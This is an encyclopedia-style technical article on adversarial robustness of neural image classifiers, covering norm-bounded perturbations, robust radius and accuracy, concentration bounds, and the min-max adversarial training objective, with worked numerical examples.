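# Adversarial robustness of neural classifiers: the epsilon-ball definition, the min-max objective and gradient-based attacks

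## Classifiers, input gradients and the discovery of adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier still answers correctly when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that a person can't tell from the first. The second picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation and written δ. Adding it to the original image x, value by value, gives the altered image x + δ.

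### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 32 × 32 pixels becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The adjustable numbers in those layers are the weights, written θ. The network outputs one number for each class, called a logit, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit.

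Logits can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class k is pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes.

For example, suppose a single-layer classifier with two classes, cat and dog, receives an image of four grey pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3). The cat logit has weights (2, −1, 1, 0) and equals 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3. The dog logit has weights (−1, 1, 0, 1) and equals −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.1. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of about 0.77 for cat and 0.23 for dog.

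Training usually measures how bad an answer is with cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, if the toy picture shows a cat, and about 1.46 if it shows a dog. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with every weight and every pixel, so an algorithm can follow its slope, whereas a count of errors stays flat and then jumps.

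### Two gradients of one loss

The gradient of the loss consists of its slopes with respect to each quantity that can vary. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, ∂L/∂θ. For each small batch of labelled images, the algorithm computes this gradient and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. In the toy case, the gradient is (0.77 − 1)x = −0.23x for the cat weights and +0.23x for the dog weights. Subtracting these gradients once from the weights lowers the loss on this picture from 0.26 to 0.18.

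The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, ∂L/∂x, which gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel. For the original toy classifier, the gradient is 0.23 × (−3, 2, −1, 1), or about (−0.69, 0.46, −0.23, 0.23). The first entry is negative and has the largest magnitude, so darkening the first pixel raises the loss fastest. Lowering that pixel by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.34 and lowers the cat probability from 0.77 to 0.71.

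In a deep network, backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. It can compute the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters θ and the input using similar amounts of computation, so an attacker needs only the tools already used for training. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare the two problems in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Training minimizes the loss over θ with the data fixed, while an attack maximizes the loss over a perturbation δ with θ fixed and δ confined to a set of permitted changes.

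### How large is a change?

Some limit on δ is essential, since otherwise the attacker could simply replace the cat with a dog. The usual limits rely on a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one number for its size. Four measures recur in this field, and they can disagree. Here they are for two perturbations of the four-pixel image:

| Measure | Rule | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) |
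|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change, ignoring sign | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |

The left-hand perturbation is larger by the first three measures and smaller by ℓ0. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but it is still commonly called one.) The choice of measure also affects what an attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reports that attacks under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limits usually change all the pixels slightly and produce a faint blur, while attacks under an ℓ1 limit tend to make large changes to a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper.

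Researchers often write an ℓ∞ limit as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning that no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may change every value by this much at once. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.031 × √3,072, or roughly 1.74, so a change that is small under one norm need not be small under another.

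Most experiments use one of four collections of labelled images, each with a portion set aside for testing and not used in training. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains everyday photographs in a thousand classes, commonly given to networks at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

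### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a network's weights to compute an input gradient exactly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, the network's design and its training data. Biggio and Roli recommend this setting for worst-case testing because a defender cannot count on keeping these details secret. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) sorts black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks use the classifier's numerical scores, and decision-based attacks use only its final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute network, uses its gradients to alter images, and tries those images on the real target.

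A black-box attacker still knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, as Biggio and Roli point out, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals. That is often enough to collect similar data and train a substitute classifier.

### From spam filters to image networks

Published research on deliberate evasion of classifiers began with email filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, with a penalty for each change the spammer makes to a message. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. When a simulated spammer with complete knowledge of the filter could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second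 filter, which accounted for the spammer's best strategy, missed only 93, but it relied on exact information about that strategy and its penalties, which no real filter would have.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied spammers with no inside knowledge of the filter. By sending test messages and noting which ones were blocked, an attacker could find 30 words that, when added to blocked spam, got half of it through. Without any test messages, an attacker could get the same result by adding 150 words or fewer from a list compiled from public texts. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because real spam was already full of random words.

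These filters were linear, so each word raised or lowered the score by a fixed amount. As late as 2013, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recount supporting evidence from a test of a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion its designers could conceive worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so the test gave little evidence of how the detector would fare against a better attack.

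Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented a better attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input. They demonstrated it on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. Small gradient steps, with a cap on the total change in brightness, turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labeled a "7", although it only weakly resembled one. They also tested PDF files, to which the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always defeated a linear detector. Attacks computed on a substitute classifier trained on just 100 files worked nearly as well as attacks that used full knowledge of the target.

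Neural networks at first appeared much more resistant. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the network's output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. When they added a second term to the search that drew the altered file towards known harmless files, the same networks became much easier to evade, so the earlier resistance had been due to a weakness in the search.

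In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, released in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks learn, and they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a prediction. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. Using an optimization procedure that repeatedly adjusted the pixels, they found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They got AlexNet, the network that had recently transformed image recognition, to label as "ostrich" a range of photographs it had originally classified correctly. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness steps.

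Random noise is far less effective than crafted perturbations at causing errors. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted perturbations about one-sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero. A network can therefore pass a test on noisy images and still misclassify images very close to ordinary ones, because random sampling almost never hits the directions that lead to these errors.

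The most consequential finding was that adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training three networks. A and B learned from the first half but had layers of different sizes. C had the same design as A but learned from the second half. The researchers then used A alone to make adversarial examples from test images and showed them to all three networks. The table gives the share that each network got wrong.

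| Change to the test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted for A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Crafted for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations just large enough to fool network A raise network C's error rate only slightly, from about 2% on unmodified images to 5.9%. Enlarging the same perturbations by about 60% raises C's error rate to 43%, while noise of that size has almost no effect. The two networks shared no training images, so their errors cannot be just accidents of one training run or one sample of data. An attacker can also use transfer against a network whose weights are secret, because a perturbation made on a substitute network may fool the target, particularly if it is somewhat larger than needed to fool the substitute.

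Later work found that adversarial examples transfer between models well beyond small digit classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this transfer across designs and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, extended the study of transfer to large models. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible perturbation can change a network's answer on most natural images and also work on other networks.

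Why such errors exist remains unsettled. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare among natural images but lie close to almost every one, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the images a network confidently assigns to a class fill so much of the space of possible images that any image lies near every class. Across 18 networks, they found that the more robust ones had smaller regions of such images, a correlation that fits their explanation but does not prove it.

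Salvatore and colleagues report that, after more than a decade of research, neural networks are still fooled by perturbations that do not fool people. In one of their examples, a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

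## What it means for a classifier to be epsilon-robust

The standard definition of robustness starts with a single input. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. The classifier is ε-robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, and the inputs x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most ε form the norm ball around x. The ball's shape depends on the norm. For an image of three pixels, the ℓ2 ball is an ordinary round ball, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron.

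Robustness at x is hard to prove because the definition covers every allowed δ. A single δ that causes an error disproves it, but even a million harmless ones are not proof, because there are too many to test them all. With a budget of 8/255, each brightness value can take up to 17 levels (the original, eight below and eight above), so the ball around one CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17^3,072 images that a file could store, a number with 3,780 digits.

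### Robust radius and robust accuracy

The robust radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. The radius is zero if the classifier gets x itself wrong. The classifier is ε-robust at x when the radius is larger than ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the classifier is ε-robust. Suppose five test images have robust radii of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Clean accuracy is 80%, because only the image with radius zero is misclassified. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, only two images have a larger radius, so robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0.06 it is 20%. Increasing ε can never raise robust accuracy, and a robust accuracy can be interpreted only if its ε is given.

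Robust accuracy treats each image as a pass or a fail, which discards information. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans. It might withstand every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans, yet random scanner noise might often fool it on the other 20%. A second network might withstand 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstand every allowed perturbation on far fewer scans. The second network has lower robust accuracy, but it would be the better choice for a hospital with noisy scanners and no attacker. Wang and colleagues therefore propose averaging over random perturbations as a complement to the worst case.

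Computing the exact radius for a deep network is usually infeasible because finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) note in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. An attack that finds an error at distance 0.02 shows that the radius is at most 0.02. Only a certificate, a proof that covers the whole ball, can show that the radius is at least some value. Salvatore and colleagues therefore describe robust accuracies measured with attacks as upper bounds, which a stronger attack may lower.

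### What the definition leaves open

Applying the definition requires a threat model that specifies the norm, the maximum perturbation size epsilon, the valid pixel values, and which kind of error counts.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the allowed perturbations to capture which images people see as similar. They used the ℓ∞ ball, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and called richer notions of similarity an important direction for later work. Their setting is still the most common one for CIFAR-10.

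Some budgets are too large to make sense. Every brightness value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform gray. Any classifier must give that gray image a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues made this point against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That figure came from testing only a one-step attack, which had evidently failed to find the gray image or anything as effective.

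The same reasoning limits robustness at smaller values of ε. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each, so no classifier can be robust at both once ε reaches d/2.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02. The attacker is therefore limited to the part of the norm ball in which every pixel stays in this range. This part can be noticeably smaller than the whole ball when an image has many black or white pixels.

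An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one, as when Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet classify images as "ostrich". The definition above concerns untargeted errors. With ten classes, a classifier is robust to untargeted errors at x exactly when it is robust to all nine targeted ones, so robustness to a single target is a weaker property.

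### The robust radius of a linear classifier

The robust radius of a linear classifier has an exact formula. A two-class linear classifier computes a score s = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each pixel times its weight and b is a constant called the bias. It outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose the correct label is +1 and the score is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score from s to s + w·δ, so the attacker wants w·δ to be as negative as the budget permits.

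Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel independently by up to ε. The best attack lowers each pixel with a positive weight and raises each pixel with a negative one, which reduces the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weight vector w. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best attack moves the input in the direction opposite to w, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the score falls by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best attack changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, and the score falls by ε times the ℓ∞ norm of w.

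The norm that converts the budget into the largest possible change in score is the dual norm, written ‖w‖∗. Formally, it is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. The dual of an ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The answer survives as long as s is greater than ε‖w‖∗, which gives

robust radius = s / ‖w‖∗.

If the correct label is −1, the numerator is −s. In both cases the numerator is the margin, which is how far the score is on the correct side of zero. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the formula for every p ≥ 1 as the distance from a point to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

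Take weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), an image x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), bias 0 and correct label +1. The score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.

| Limit on the attacker | Dual norm of w | Robust radius | Perturbation that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 1/3.5 = 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286, −0.286) |
| ℓ2 | √5.25 = 2.291 | 1/2.291 = 0.436 | (−0.381, 0.190, −0.095) |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

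Any budget larger than the radius is enough to make the score negative. The three radii describe the same image and the same boundary, so a radius of 0.436 in one norm does not mean the classifier is more robust than a radius of 0.286 in another. A high score does not show robustness either, because multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the score to 10 but also multiplies the dual norm by 10, which leaves every radius unchanged.

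All three perturbations in the table keep the pixels between 0 and 1, so the formula is exact here. With a bias of 0.2, it would underestimate the ℓ1 radius. The score would be 1.2, and the formula would give a radius of 0.6, which assumes the attacker can lower the first pixel by 0.6. But that pixel starts at 0.5, and lowering it to 0 removes only 1.0 from the score. The attacker has to remove the remaining 0.2 through the second pixel, whose weight is half as large. This takes a change of 0.2, so the true radius among valid images is 0.7.

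With more than two classes, the margin over each rival class is the difference between two logits, and the weights to use are the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The robust radius is the smallest ratio of margin to weight norm over all rivals. In the cat-and-dog classifier of the previous section, the logits are 1.3 and 0.1, so the margin is 1.2, and the weights differ by (3, −2, 1, −1). For a picture of a cat, the ℓ∞ radius is 1.2/7, or about 0.17, and the ℓ2 radius is 1.2/√15, or about 0.31.

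### Three meanings of "wrong"

The definition compares the answer at the perturbed input, x′ = x + δ, with the correct label of the original x. There are other ways to decide whether the answer at x′ is an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions in use:

- Prediction change: the answer at x′ differs from the classifier's own answer at x.
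- Corrupted instance: the answer at x′ differs from the true label of x.
- Error region: the answer at x′ differs from the true label of x′.

A one-dimensional example shows how they differ. Let x be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the true label "high" when x is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The attacker can move x by up to 0.1. The table gives the share of inputs at which each of three classifiers counts as robust.

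| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: "high" from 0.5 up | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Slightly off: "high" from 0.52 up | 98% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Constant: always "high" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

The perfect classifier loses 20 points under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. For example, an attacker can move an input from 0.55 to 0.46, which changes the answer from "high" to "low". This is a failure under both definitions, even though "low" is correct for 0.46. The constant classifier is useless, but it has a perfect score under prediction change because its answer never varies. Wang and colleagues object to prediction change because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would satisfy it.

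Only under the error-region definition is the perfect classifier fully robust. This definition is also very sensitive to small mistakes. Moving the threshold by 0.02 creates an error rate of 2%, and the attacker can reach those errors from 22% of all inputs.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions can give different results in a standard learning problem too. The inputs are strings of random bits, and the true rule outputs "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose there are 10 such bits, and a learned rule also requires 50 irrelevant bits to be 1. Both rules almost always output "no", so they disagree on only about one string in a thousand. An attacker has to flip about 30 bits of a typical string to make the learned rule output "yes", so the rule looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But it is fragile under the error-region definition,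 because flipping about five bits is enough to make the true rule output "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no".

Image benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition. Salvatore and colleagues give the version used for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks: an image counts as robust only if the network gives its correct label throughout the ball. According to Wang and colleagues, benchmarks use this definition because measuring the error region would require a true label for every perturbed image, which nobody has.

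The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree when the true label is the same everywhere in the ball, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of x is then the same as comparing it with the true label of x′. The prediction-change definition also agrees with them if the classifier is right about x. The assumption is usually reasonable for photographs and small budgets, since a person sees the same object before and after the change, though some images do change their true label inside the ball.

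### How a 1% error rate can expose most inputs

Under the error-region definition, there are proven limits on robustness that hold for every classifier. Diochnos and colleagues consider uniformly random strings of n bits and measure a perturbation's size by the number of bits it flips. For large n, if a classifier errs on 1% of strings, an attacker can raise its error to 50% by flipping at most about 1.17√n bits in each string, and to 99% with about 2.34√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, reaching 50% error takes at most about 117 flips per string, or 1.2% of the bits.

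The proof treats the errors as a region of space. An attacker who can flip up to r bits can succeed from any string within r flips of that region, so the attacker's reach depends on how much the region grows when every string within distance r is added. A compact region grows more slowly than one scattered in small pieces, which has more boundary. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, for bit strings, the slowest-growing region of a given volume is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some number of flips of one central string. Similarly, a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area.

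If the ball is centered at the string of all zeros, it contains every string with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string follows a bell curve with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. For the ball to hold 1% of all strings, k must lie 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about n/2 − 1.17√n. Each permitted flip extends the ball's radius by one, so 1.17√n flips extend it to n/2, where the ball contains half of all strings. Every other error region of the same volume grows at least as fast, so none needs more flips to reach half of all strings.

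In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes about √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2 flips, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Cutting the initial error by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the number of flips needed to reach 50%, from 1.17√n to 2.38√n. The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, because it has no error region to expand. It also proves only that nearby errors exist, and finding them might take an attacker an infeasible amount of computation.

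Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar bound for spheres and tested it on networks trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in hundreds of dimensions. Among error regions of a given size on a sphere, the one with the greatest average distance from other points is a cap, the piece cut off by a plane. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is roughly 0.10, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

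One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that searched only along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for each network's error rate, so the only way to gain much robustness on this task was to make fewer errors. A simpler network with a quadratic layer, given unlimited training data, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

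In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument to every concentrated space, in which any region that holds at least half of the probability lies close to almost all the rest. Many standard distributions have this property, including those in which the parts of an input are independent. They left open whether the distribution of natural images has it.

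### Why the bounds do not settle the matter for images

Suppose the true labels divide random bit strings into two equal classes. The formula above applies to classes as well as error regions, so expanding either class from 50% to 99% of the space takes about 1.17√n flips. At least 98% of all strings therefore lie within that distance of a string with a different true label. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes the general form of this result for spheres, balls and cubes, which is that however one divides such a space into a few sizable classes, most points have a neighbor in another class. Truth proximity thus fails for nearly every bit string at the budget where the 1.17√n bound takes effect, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat to any viewer after a change of 8/255.

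Gilmer and colleagues searched the space of MNIST images for a region that contains 1% of the digits but is far from the rest, and found one at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometrically, the network's errors could therefore have been about five times farther away without being fewer.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. They searched a dataset for a region of a given size that grows as little as possible under a given budget. They built the candidate regions from boxes or balls. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead, because the dual-norm formula gives the exact distance from any image to a half-space. On artificial data where the theoretical answer is 84.13%, their search found 84.18%. The table shows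 how much the best regions grew in each study under ℓ∞ budgets.

| Images | Budget | Approximate size of error region | After expansion, 2019 method | After expansion, 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Each search finds one region that grows slowly, but a slower one may exist, so the smaller figures are closer to the true minimum. At the usual perturbation budget, an error region containing 5% of CIFAR-10 images needs to grow to only about 6.3%. Concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with 5% clean error to reach nearly 94% robust accuracy. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing networks are vulnerable on these datasets.

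Prescott and colleagues construct such a classifier on paper by reversing the true labels inside the chosen half-space, which does not show that anyone could train it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the search ignores labels. For two bell-shaped clusters of data, it puts all the errors at the far edge of one cluster, where the examples are easiest to classify, while a trained classifier errs mostly near the boundary between the clusters.

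To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with labels from many people for each image. They required the error region to contain images about as ambiguous to people as those the best networks misclassify. At 8/255, this lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy for a classifier with at least 8% clean error from about 90% to about 82%. The best network of that kind at the time reached 66%, so accounting for ambiguous images reduced the gap between it and the ceiling from about 24 points to about 16.

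Recent work leaves open whether adversarial examples are inevitable. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the assumptions behind the inevitability proofs fail if the images of each class occupy small regions of the space, and theory alone then cannot settle the question. A robust classifier might still not exist in that case, because the regions of different classes might lie too close together. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere bound is a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

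A robust classifier may exist but be hard to find. The textbook gives a theorem about learning problems in which the data contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm from one broad class, those that learn only from statistical averages over the data, can find it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, emphasize the amount of data instead. They argue that the absence of a robust classifier is a poor explanation for the difficulty with images, because people usually recognize objects both accurately and robustly. They construct a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but learning a robust one, which also exists, requires exponentially many examples. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in how robust a classifier became.

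## The min-max training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on unmodified images:

minimize over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ].

Here L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y, and E is the average over all the images the network might receive. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on x with the highest loss that an allowed perturbation of x can produce:

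minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The quantity in brackets is the adversarial loss. With ε = 0, the only allowed perturbation is δ = 0, and the formula reduces to the ordinary training objective. Averaging over all possible images is impossible, so both ordinary and adversarial training average over a training set.

The ordinary training objective and the min-max objective can rank the same networks differently. Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on unmodified images and 2.0 on their worst allowed versions, while another has 0.3 and 0.6. The first network is better under the ordinary objective, but the second is better under the min-max objective because its loss on the worst allowed versions is lower.

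Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image. If it were outside, a single δ would have to apply to every image, like the universal perturbations in the first section. For example, perturbation A might give losses of 2.0 and 0.2 on two images, while perturbation B gives 0.2 and 2.0. Using A on the first image and B on the second gives an average loss of 2.0, but using either perturbation on both images gives only 1.1. The per-image version is also convenient to compute because, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, the maximization splits into independent problems, one for each training image.

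Mądry and colleagues call the attacker's problem the inner maximization and the defender's problem the outer minimization. This split let them describe earlier attacks as approximate solutions to the inner problem and earlier defenses as attempts to solve the outer one.

With cross-entropy, if the adversarial loss of an image is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the classifier is ε-robust at that image, because the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ε-ball and no other class can exceed it. This holds only for the true maximum of the loss, which an attack may fail to reach. Even computing the true maximum for every training image would not show how the network behaves on new images.

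### Older worst-case methods

Mądry and colleagues trace the formula back to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 paper *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. Wald's decision maker does not know the true state of the world and chooses the rule whose largest expected loss over the possible states is smallest. Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, applies the same approach to problems with uncertain data, looking for a decision that remains good for every value the data might take within a stated set. In adversarial training, that set is the norm ball around each image.

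Researchers had connected this idea to classifiers well before adversarial images were discovered. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training objective penalizes large weights. They proved that training with this penalty is equivalent to solving a robust optimization problem in which the training points may move.

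In 2015, Huang, Xu and colleagues (*Learning with a Strong Adversary*) and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (*Understanding Adversarial Training*) applied a min-max objective to neural networks. According to Mądry and colleagues, both groups considered the inner problem hard to solve and used a one-step approximation. The 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which the previous section showed to be impossible, came from the paper by Shaham and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues kept the objective but used a many-step search for the inner problem, which a later section describes.

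### An exact solution for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin is m = y(w·x + b) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)). This is the two-class cross-entropy loss when the correct class has predicted probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

This loss always falls as the margin rises, so the perturbation with the highest loss is the one with the lowest margin. The previous section showed that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and no more. The adversarial loss is therefore

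ln(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

For other norms, the dual norm of w takes the place of ‖w‖₁.

The example in the previous section had weights (2, −1, 0.5), an image (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.313. With ε = 0.3, the margin shrinks by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 to −0.05, and the loss rises to 0.718. This is above ln 2 because ε exceeds the image's robust radius of 0.286.

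The min-max problem is now a plain minimization with no search for δ. It is also convex in the weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. With deep networks, training still requires a search for δ, and the problem is not convex in the weights.

The formula also shows that the best weights depend on the attacker's norm. For example, suppa training set of two-pixel images, with brightness measured relative to mid-gray, might contain only (0.4, 0.3) with label +1 and (−0.4, −0.3) with label −1. The weights (0.4, 0.3) give the largest possible ℓ2 radius, 0.5, but their ℓ∞ radius is 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second pixel, give the largest possible ℓ∞ radius, 0.4, but their ℓ2 radius is also only 0.4.

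*The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that training must enlarge the margin in the geometry of the threat model. It criticizes earlier methods for not accounting for the implicit bias of gradient descent, which favors some solutions over others even when the objective does not.

### How it differs from an ℓ1 penalty

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 regularization, which discourages large weights by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. But the adversarial term is inside the loss function, so its effect depends on how well the classifier does on each image. The table uses the same weights and ε = 0.3 for three images with different margins.

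| Margin | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.718 | 0.405 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.052 | 1.046 |

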